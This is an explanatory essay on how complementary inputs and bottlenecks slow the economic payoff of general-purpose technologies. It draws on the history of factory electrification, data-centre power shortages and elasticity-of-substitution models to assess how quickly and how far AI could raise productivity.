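# Complementary bottlenecks in the spread of general-purpose technologies and the deployment of advanced AI

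## General-purpose technologies and the inputs they depend on

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity and computing are the standard examples, and some economists now add artificial intelligence. Such a technology is rarely worth much by itself. A computer needs electricity, software and someone who knows how to use it, and a firm gets the full return only after reorganizing its work around the machine. Economists call these complementary inputs because they make the technology more valuable. The one in shortest supply is the bottleneck. How soon AI changes an economy depends partly on how good the AI is and partly on how quickly people can supply its complementary inputs. Supply will matter less if AI turns out to need less than earlier technologies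 did.

Two data centres in Santa Clara, California, the home town of the chip designer Nvidia, stood empty in November 2025 because the city's utility could not yet deliver enough electricity (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*). The developer Digital Realty had applied to build one of them, a four-storey building, in 2019. The utility expected to finish a $450 million upgrade in 2028, nine years after that application. Digital Realty spends a fifth to a quarter of a project's final cost on the bare building, and its fully fitted US centres average $13.3 million per megawatt. At those rates, an empty shell for a 48-megawatt site ties up roughly $130–160 million, and probably more at Silicon Valley prices.

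Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him as saying, "It's not a supply issue of chips." He lacked "warm shells", which TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* explains as empty data-centre buildings ready to take hardware. Nadella did not say which sites he meant, so the size of the problem is hard to judge from his remark.

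### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Before them, most formal theories of growth treated technology as a single number that multiplied whatever labour and capital produced. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, looked instead at a few particular technologies that seemed to drive whole eras of growth, and picked out three features they shared. Many industries use the technology as an input. It has room for continued technical improvement. And an improvement in it makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it, a property they called innovational complementarity. (Economists shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which has no connection with the GPT in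 the names of OpenAI's models.)

The third feature separates a general-purpose technology from a merely popular one. A better light bulb raises productivity while people are still buying it, but the effect fades once everyone has one. A better computer chip lets a carmaker or a hospital supplier invent something that was not worth inventing before, and sales of that invention give the chipmaker a reason to improve the chip again. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) called electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important cases so far.

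This feature also explains why the gains tend to come late. If much of a technology's value lies in what other people invent with it, the firm that makes the technology does not control when the gains arrive. A chipmaker can release a better chip every year and still have to wait for carmakers to design cars that use it.

### From invention to diffusion

"AI progress" can refer to several processes that need not happen together. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four. Invention is the development of new methods. Product development, which the essay calls innovation, turns a method into something people can use. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use it, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and deepens across an economy. A fifth term,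 deployment, means putting an AI system to work on real tasks, whether inside or outside the company that built it.

The history of the chatbot shows how much the speeds can differ. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI's first GPT model followed in 2018 with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and GPT-3 had up to 175 billion in 2020. Using these models mostly meant writing code or visiting a website for developers until late 2022, five years after the transformer's invention, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave one of them a conversational interface. Adoption was then fast, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Diffusion has been slower, with about 17% of US firms using AI of any kind in March 2026 and 13% of US workers using it daily at the end of 2025.

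The speed of one stage of a technology's spread does not reliably predict the speed of another, and forecasters sometimes misunderstand each other because they are forecasting different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its authors, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last. One expert's prediction of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and another's prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

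Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI can do, since a dangerous capability can have consequences before many people have access to it. Labour policy can respond to economic effects as they appear, because these leave more time to watch and adjust.

### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Suppose each unit of chips in a data centre needs one unit of electric power, and together the two produce one unit of computing. The operator can draw power from the grid or generate it on site.

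| Chips | Grid power | On-site power | Computing produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

With ten units of chips and four of power, the site produces four units of computing and leaves six units of chips idle. Doubling the chips would not increase output, but one more unit of power would raise it to five. Chips and power are complements, which means that more of one raises the value of the other. An eleventh unit of chips would add no computing while the site has four units of power, but it would add one unit if the site had eleven.

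Grid power and on-site power are substitutes, because either can run the chips. Once the operator has installed eight units of its own generation, the site has twelve units of power for ten of chips. Chips now limit output, so an extra unit of grid power, which used to add a unit of computing, adds nothing. Firms that remove one bottleneck usually meet another, so a forecast that counts only today's shortage will be too optimistic about what happens when it ends.

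The AI infrastructure company Crusoe has made roughly this substitution at its campus in Abilene, Texas. While it waits for more grid capacity, it has built a 300-megawatt gas plant there and serves the first 1.2 gigawatts of the campus with a mixture of grid and on-site electricity, Saxena (2026) reported in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*. Crusoe still needs as much electricity as before, but it now gets some of it on site.

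Few inputs fit together as rigidly as in the table. An office short of trained staff can use untrained staff and get worse results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A rule can create a bottleneck just as a physical shortage can. If a law firm buys a fast AI drafting tool but still requires a partner to read every page, the partner's reading speed limits how quickly the firm can finish documents.

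Economists often judge a technology's economic benefit by its effect on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth as the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. The empty building in Santa Clara counts as capital but produces nothing, so it lowers the estimate while it stands empty.

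### Whether AI belongs on the list

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (*International Productivity Monitor*, spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and two colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board checked generative AI, which produces text, images or code, against the three features. On breadth of use, they point to studies of job descriptions that find possible uses in a wide range of work, and to firms in healthcare, finance and electricity that are experimenting with it. Actual use is uneven. In May 2026, 31% of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI and related skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

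Further inventions include coding assistants, software that connects models to robots, and agents that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

The article judges continued improvement by whether the same spending accomplishes more, because labour productivity rises only when it does. This is a stricter test than benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by spending more on training. AI seems to pass this test too. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 one in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell nearly sixtyfold in 17 years.

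Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, and strong evidence only that it has the potential to be one. Their main doubt is whether the companies that use it will reorganise themselves enough, which they call "an open question". Research that Bresnahan published in 2024 gives some reason for this doubt. He found that earlier kinds of AI caught on mainly where they required little complementary innovation, as in companies that had been digital from the start. If generative AI follows the same path, a few sectors could gain a great deal while the rest of the economy gains little. However, those earlier systems needed company-wide data and teams drawn from several departments before they were useful. A chatbot requires much less of a firm at first, though perhaps not much less by the time the firm wants to use it to run a whole process.

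### Size, delay and the source of the delay

Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a claim about how long its effects will last once they arrive, but it does not settle when they will arrive. Engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, and the surge in productivity that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years later. Another technology could bring a small gain quickly, so the size of the gain and the time it takes to arrive are separate questions. For example, ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months is relevant to how long AI's gain will take but hardly relevant to how large it will be.

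The size of generative AI's effect on productivity also depends on the baseline. Baily and colleagues point out that older machine learning has been contributing to productivity for years, and that its contribution may now be fading. If so, generative AI would have to match that contribution just to keep productivity growing at its recent pace. It could therefore be very successful without visibly changing the growth rate in national statistics.

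A third question, often overlooked in discussions of timing, is who or what causes the wait. In Santa Clara the cause is mostly engineering, since the utility has to build the extra capacity. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage is building a 1.3-gigawatt campus for the software company Oracle, the immediate obstacle is a legal procedure. TechRadar's *Why Oracle's 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (2026) traces the delay to the state regulator's review of a new transmission line. The transmission company applied in September 2025, then altered the project and filed 564 more documents. The regulator was no longer sure what it was being asked to approve, and it closed the case in September 2026 without a decision. The company refiled eight days later, and the review began again. By then two of the buildings already had walls and roofs.

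The regulator was only partly to blame, since the applicant kept changing its plans and somebody still has to build the line after approval. But the difference between the two sites matters in practice, because a legislature can shorten a review but can't complete a substation by passing a law. Often nobody enforces the delay, and people are just slow to change how they work. Rules also hold back only those who obey them or whom the authorities can catch, so they are a weak restraint on anyone who intends to use AI for harm. A shortage of electricity or laboratory equipment holds back everyone who needs these inputs, whatever their intentions.

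People who accept most of these facts still disagree sharply about what they imply. Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. Sarma and colleagues describe, without endorsing, the opposing view that sufficiently capable AI will remove or bypass the bottlenecks, because it can adapt to each organisation and work on the obstacles to its own deployment.

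## What factories waited for before electricity paid off

Electricity in American factories is the standard example of a general-purpose technology that took decades to pay off. Manufacturers were running machines on it by 1883, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, puts electricity's share of the power used in US manufacturing at under 10% in 1900 and almost 80% in 1930. Historians broadly agree on these dates but not on what caused the delay. Some say owners had to wear out their old plants and learn to design new ones. Others say most factories could not get cheap electricity for much of the period.

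### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, typically three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed these arrangements largely from the engineering journals of the time. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Fire could spread between floors through the holes cut in the ceilings for belts. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

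The first electric motors changed little of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms with electricity from a dam upriver. The mill no longer had to generate its own power, but belts still carried that power through the building.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A group could stop when it had no work, and a broken shaft halted one workshop instead of the whole factory. Group drive also gave builders more freedom. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Middletown, Connecticut, had six wings at right angles to the main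 building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central engine. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but energy was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%.

The last step, which engineers called unit drive, was to put a motor on each machine. This did not obviously save money on power equipment, because a factory with unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one whose machines shared motors. A shared motor could be fairly small because the machines in a group rarely all worked at full power together, whereas an individual motor had to meet its machine's peak demand.

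Removing the overhead shafting let the owner arrange machines in the order of the work, light the room properly and run a crane along the ceiling. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figure came from manufacturers' own accounts, and it may be too high because those who regretted buying motors were probably less likely to discuss them at technical meetings.

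Unit drive also required machines that could take a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as a trend. Nobody collected statistics on how factories distributed their power, but from evidence like this Devine concludes that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. His figures for manufacturing as a whole show that the gains came late.

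| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, half of factory drive switched to electricity, and output per hour rose by 28%. Over the next ten years it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise in that decade.

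### Why owners kept their old plants

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he used it to explain why economists could see so little benefit from computers. He and Gavin Wright set out the argument about factories more fully in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). They attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to existing factories, whose buildings and machines suited steam or water power, still worked, and were not profitable to replace.

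Suppose a steam-driven mill costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric mill would cost $85,000 a year to run and $200,000 to build, and interest and wear would add 10% of the construction cost, or $20,000, each year. The owner of a steam mill should keep it, because switching would raise his yearly cost to $105,000. A newcomer must pay for a new mill either way. If a steam mill costs $180,000 to build, the same 10% charge brings its yearly cost to $118,000, so he builds the electric one. Electric mills therefore spread only as fast as old mills wear out and new ones open.

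An owner who added motors to an old plant got little of electricity's benefit, because the full gain required a different building. David and Wright describe single-storey factories in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next, under lighter roofs and walls that no longer had to carry shafting. Manufacturers also had to learn how to use electric power. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, an electric utility, offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge, which suggests that many customers could not have managed the change alone.

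The boom of the 1920s paid for many new factories. After growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause, since separate inventions would more likely have favoured a few industries.

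They think there were other common causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended with the war, and the real hourly cost of industrial labour was 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. The real price of electricity from utilities had also fallen substantially after 1914–17, so some factories may have been waiting for cheaper power.

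### Faster gains near hydroelectric plants

National figures don't distinguish factories that had cheap electricity but were slow to use it from factories that had none. In the working paper *Powering Up Productivity* (2020, revised 2024), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues used geography to tell them apart. Around 1900, sending electricity far was impossible or too expensive, and hydroelectric plants made it much more cheaply than steam-powered stations. A manufacturer's chance of getting cheap power therefore depended heavily on whether there was a hydroelectric plant nearby.

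They assembled census data from 1890 to 1940 on 142 industries in 134 urban areas. For each industry they took the horsepower it used per unit of output in 1890, before electric motors were common, as a measure of how much it stood to gain from cheap power. For each county they recorded whether a sizeable hydroelectric plant stood within 70 km of its centre. Beyond that distance the advantage in electricity prices and use disappeared. They then estimated this equation separately for each census year:

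Δlog(*y*) = γ × *HP* × *Prox* + θ(industry) + θ(county) + ε

Here Δlog(*y*) is the growth in an industry's labour productivity in one county since 1890. *HP* is the industry's energy intensity, and *Prox* is 1 if the county has a hydroelectric plant within 70 km and 0 otherwise. The θ terms remove anything that affected an industry nationwide, or a county across all its industries, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest, γ, measures how much larger the gap in productivity growth between energy-intensive and other industries was near hydropower than elsewhere.

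For example, suppose that near hydroelectric plants, productivity grew 15 percentage points more in flour milling, which used a lot of power, than in a trade that used little. Suppose that far from the plants, it grew only 5 points more. Flour milling improving everywhere would not explain the 10-point difference, and neither would counties with hydropower being richer.

In 1880, having hydropower nearby raised productivity no more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity than in one at the 25th. By 1900, it had raised productivity about 4% more in the more energy-intensive industry. By 1920 the difference was 10–11%, and it stayed there until 1940.

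When Fiszbein and colleagues left out geography and compared energy-intensive industries with the rest nationwide, as earlier researchers had mostly done, the gain showed up only in 1930. They conclude that electricity paid off quickly where it was cheap, but that it was cheap in too few places to move the national average. On this account, the scarce input was affordable power at the factory, and the technology that lagged was long-distance transmission.

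They also found that factories reorganised quickly once they had power. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries near hydropower had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. One of their examples is a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that began running on hydroelectric power in 1894. General Electric had to design alternating-current motors for the mill that were at least six times as powerful as any it had made before.

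The result for 1920 is more secure than the one for 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues used a 1912 map to decide which counties had hydropower, and it may include plants that did not exist in 1900. When they counted only counties with a plant already running in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, although a gain still appeared by 1920. Electricity also drove less than 5% of factory machinery nationally in 1899, so 4% is a large effect to attribute to it by 1900, even near a power plant.

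The method also can't measure a gain that was the same in every county. If new layouts raised productivity in the 1920s equally in counties with and without hydropower, the θ terms would absorb the whole improvement. The study is therefore good evidence that manufacturers with cheap power did not have to wait until the 1920s for a return, but much weaker evidence of how far redesign caused that decade's surge.

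Productivity could also be a poor guide to whether factories were benefiting from electricity. In places where an industry consisted of small firms, output and employment grew together, and output per worker did not change significantly until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues think small firms faced more competition and used cheaper power to expand, while large ones kept more of the benefit as profit.

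### What changed inside the mills

Damron could follow individual factories, which is rare for this period because the census's factory records no longer exist. He built a record of 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 from reports that North Carolina's labour department published on the state's manufacturers. At the start, 5% of the mills used electricity and 82% used steam. By the end, 83% used electricity.

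Electrified mills were more productive, but perhaps only because good managers both ran better mills and bought motors sooner. Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, and allowed for changes that affected all mills in a given year. Electrification raised labour productivity by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. Total factor productivity accounts for the extra machinery and horsepower, and it rose nearly as much as labour productivity, so Damron infers that most of the gain came from reorganising production. His estimates could still include the effect of better management if mills hired better managers just as they electrified, although he found that a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify.

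Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced barely more per worker than those with no electricity. This is consistent with David and Wright's account, in which old equipment limited the benefits of new motors. This evidence is weaker than the before-and-after result because Damron compared different mills with one another.

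He also asked why so many owners held back from such a profitable change, and found several obstacles:

- **Distance.** In industries other than cotton, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those over 70 km away. Between 30 and 70 km there was no advantage.
- **Money.** Factories that belonged to corporations were much more likely to be electric than those with a single owner, mostly because they had more capital.
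- **Existing equipment.** Mills that ran on water power, which cost little once the wheel was in place, converted more slowly than steam-powered ones.

Owners of new mills had no old plant to protect, and 117 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 used electricity. Of the other 19, three had moved into an existing factory and five were in towns where no other mill was electric. Old plant and missing power lines were therefore still holding some owners back in the 1920s. North Carolina built much of its textile industry late, and by 1929 its cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

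Damron's estimated gain of 9% per converted cotton mill is too small to match other estimates of electrification's effect. He cites estimates, including David's, that electrification accounted for a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright's figures put that growth at about 76%, so even a quarter of it would be 19%. Gains of 9% could not produce that even if every factory in the country had converted during the decade, and electricity's share of factory power rose by only about 25 percentage points. Perhaps cotton mills gained less than other factories did. Among 1,140 plants in other industries that Damron could trace between 1915 and 1920, output per worker rose by about 25% with electrification. New factories may also have gained more than converted ones, as David's account implies. Or the estimates may attribute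 to electricity some growth that came from the changes in the labour market.

Together, the studies suggest that different things held back different factories. A mill far from any power line needed a line first. Once it had one, its owner might still lack the money to convert, or might have a water wheel too good to scrap. David's explanation fits established factories that already had cheap power, and it fits the 1920s best. Before about 1914, the supply of electricity probably mattered more than he allowed.

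### Computers, and what history can say about AI

David's interest in this history began with a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

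Economists had three main explanations. The statistics might be missing the gains (the productivity J-curve, discussed later, is a precise version of this idea). Enthusiasts might have oversold computers. Or the gains might be real but dependent on new skills, new kinds of organisation and new rules that take decades to put in place, which was David's view. The economist Daniel Sichel also calculated that computers and software were still such a small part of the country's capital that they could have added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. Electricity in 1900 was likewise used too little to raise the national average much, however well it worked for those who had it.

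American labour productivity began growing faster in 1997, ten years after Solow's remark. This looked like the recovery David had been predicting, but in January 2000 he avoided calling it proof. Even optimistic academic economists were waiting to see whether the upturn would last. David warned that no market mechanism guaranteed a lasting recovery.

Electricity and computers show that a valuable technology can be in wide use for decades before national productivity responds. Weak national productivity figures in AI's early years are therefore poor evidence that AI is useless, though they aren't evidence that it is valuable either. Economists study electricity and computers because both eventually paid off, and a technology that was never going to pay off would have looked much the same early on. David expected some of the investment in any such transition to go into "blind alleys".

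Two cases also cannot establish a timetable for AI. The main evidence comes from one country, and the productivity surge in its factories followed a world war and the end of mass immigration. David (1989) cautioned that the analogy between computers and electricity would have many limitations if taken very literally. Predicting a forty-year wait for AI because electricity had one takes the analogy too literally.

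The dispute over electricity is more useful for deciding what to watch with AI. An office doesn't have to be within 70 km of a data centre to use AI, though the data centre itself needs a great deal of local power. If expensive or unavailable electricity was the main obstacle for factories, most firms face a much lower barrier today, and those already using AI heavily should show clear gains within a few years. If the main obstacle was redesigning plants that still worked, cheap access to AI will help much less. Many firms would then fit AI into their existing procedures and gain about as little as the cotton mills that added electricity to their steam engines.

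## How the scarcest input limits output

How much a shortage of one input limits output depends on how easily other inputs can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and their forecasts for AI are very sensitive to its value. Unlimited cognitive work from AI would raise output by 19% if the elasticity is 0.3, but would more than triple it if the elasticity is 0.75.

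### When one bad step spoils the product

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production (1993), a product's value depends on the quality of every task that goes into it, and the qualities multiply. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts how the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger helped inspire the theory. The shuttle exploded after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in record cold and leaked.

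Suppose a product takes ten tasks and the firm does each of them at 95% of perfect quality. Its output is then worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of what perfect work would be worth. If the firm perfects nine of the tasks, output rises to 95% and cannot rise further until the tenth improves. If the tenth task is only at 50%, output is limited to 50% even when the other nine are perfect.

An improvement is also worth more when the rest of the work is good. Raising one of ten tasks from 95% to 100% adds three percentage points to output when the other nine are at 95%, and five points when they are at 100%. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. One ruined step can also ruin everything else, so Jones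 (2026) thinks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI's dangers may arrive sooner than its benefits.

Multiplying works for quality, which cannot exceed 100%, but less well for quantity. If output were the amount of software times the amount of checking, a firm with one overworked checker could keep making up for the shortage by adding software. Economists rule this out by using a different formula for tasks measured by quantity.

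### A formula for tasks that come in amounts

Economists write the elasticity of substitution as σ. Chips and power, which can't replace each other at all, have a σ of 0. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements and every one of them is essential. The usual formula for combining two tasks, in amounts *A* and *B*, is:

*Y* = (*A*^((σ−1)/σ) + *B*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to *Y* = 1/(1/*A* + 1/*B*). Suppose *A* is a law firm's drafting and *B* is its checking. If both are 100, output is 50. Doubling the drafting raises output to 67, and ten times as much drafting raises it to 91. With unlimited drafting, 1/*A* falls to zero and output reaches 100, the amount of checking. Checking is then a weak link, meaning an essential task that limits total output.

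The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used this formula to ask how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Their argument takes a few lines. Give the two kinds of task weights, *a* and *b*, to allow for some tasks mattering more than others:

*Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = *a* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + *b* × *B*^((σ−1)/σ)

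Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term with *A* in it shrinks to zero as *A* becomes infinite. That leaves *Y* = *b*^(σ/(σ−1)) × *B*. Nobody can observe the weight *b*. In a competitive market, however, it is tied to the share of spending that goes to the *B* tasks, which statisticians can measure. If the *A* tasks took a share *s* of all spending beforehand, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

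Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so 1/(1−*s*) is 1.0204. At σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, the exponent is 0.43, and infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9%. They also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose half of this pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one third.

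| σ | Exponent | Output if software (*s* = 2%) is infinitely productive | Output if half of paid labour (*s* = 1/3) is infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |

Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft has 1.18 where the formula gives 1.19, but Jones's later journal article has the formula's 19% gain. In slides from May 2026, Jones put the gain from infinite software at 2%, which is the result for σ = 0.5. His and Tonetti's preferred value of σ gives less than half that gain.

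The limit on output disappears as σ approaches 1 because the exponent, σ/(1−σ), grows without bound. At σ = 0.99, infinite software alone would multiply output more than sevenfold. When σ is 1, a task keeps the same share of spending however plentiful it becomes. Every further 1% of software therefore adds the same 0.02% to output, and output can keep growing without limit. When σ is below 1, a task's share of spending shrinks as the task becomes plentiful, so each further 1% adds less than the one before.

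Computers offer a test of this. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to the Jones article that Conversable Economist discusses. Yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. It fell even though businesses kept finding new uses for computers, which should have pushed it up. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, though it doesn't show how far below.

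### What happens to the time that automation frees

The 19% figure holds the amount of all other work constant, as if the people who used to do the cognitive work did nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the jobs that still needed people, and did them as well as the people already there, the amount of that work would double. The same formula, still with σ at 0.3, would then give a gain of about 48%. Accountants can't all become electricians or nurses in a year, so the gain would be closer to 19% at first and could grow as people retrained.

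*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies how workers use the time that automation frees within a single job. As in Kremer's model, output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and a machine can take over any of them at a given quality. The worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

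For example, suppose a consultant has six hours to research, write and check a report. A task done in two hours reaches 60% quality, and each further hour adds ten percentage points. A perfect report is worth $1,000. An AI tool can do any of the three tasks at 90% quality and costs $250 per task.

| Tasks given to AI | Hours for each remaining task | Value of the report | Cost of the tools | Value after tool costs |
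|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $216 | $0 | $216 |
| 1 | 3 | $441 | $250 | $191 |
| 2 | 6 | $810 | $500 | $310 |
| 3 | none | $729 | $750 | −$21 |

A manager who tried the AI on one task would find that it lost the firm $25 a report, and might decide that the technology wasn't ready. Using it on two tasks would gain the firm $94 a report, because the consultant could spend all six hours on the third task and do it perfectly. A firm that evaluates each tool separately can therefore miss tools that are profitable only when used together.

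Adoption can also be sudden even when the technology improves gradually. In this example, the firm would be better off buying no tools if they did their tasks at 84% quality, but it should buy two if they did them at 85%.

The consultant's time also becomes more valuable. With no tools, an extra hour on one of the tasks would add $36 to the report's value, while with two tools, the sixth hour on the remaining task adds $81. Workers can therefore earn more after a firm has automated most of their job. Jones thinks this explains why there are more radiologists today, and why they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so software that reads scans leaves them plenty to do. Hospitals may also be ordering more scans than in 2016, which would have raised pay with or without the software.

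Many forecasts of job losses add up how much of each job AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such forecasts will overstate the losses where tasks are complements. Their paper is theoretical, so it shows that bundled adoption can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different argument. In that paper, automating a step is worthwhile when AI can also handle the steps next to it, because one system can then do a longer stretch of the work without handing it back to a person. The North Carolina cotton mills that added some electricity to their steam engines may be an early case of buying only part of a bundle.

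### Two simulated futures

The formula for infinite productivity leaves out timing, so Jones and Tonetti built a larger model in which firms automate more tasks as machines improve. People or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The switch brings almost no gain at first because the two cost the same at that moment, but gains follow because machines improve faster than people do.

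They estimate that in the US private sector since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines on tasks already automated, the country would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. The tasks still done by people would have increasingly limited output.

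The model then simulates the economy from 2020 onward. Economic output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve the machines. Better machines can then take over more production and research. Growth therefore leads to more growth, but the tasks that still need people slow it down. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two sets of numbers.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer sector |
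|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosive growth | not for at least 75 years | around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

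They chose the slow case's numbers to match the private sector's record. The model roughly reproduces the share of income that went to capital in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, given the share of tasks that firms had automated by each date (33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023). In this case, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth continued at 2%.

The fast case assumes that everything from farming to nursing improves at the computer industry's rate. It also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual long-run rate in the United States. It is therefore more useful for showing how long weak links can delay explosive growth, even in favourable conditions, than as a forecast. "Explosive" here means that income becomes infinite at a definite date. In a real economy, something outside the model, such as land or energy, would run short long before then.

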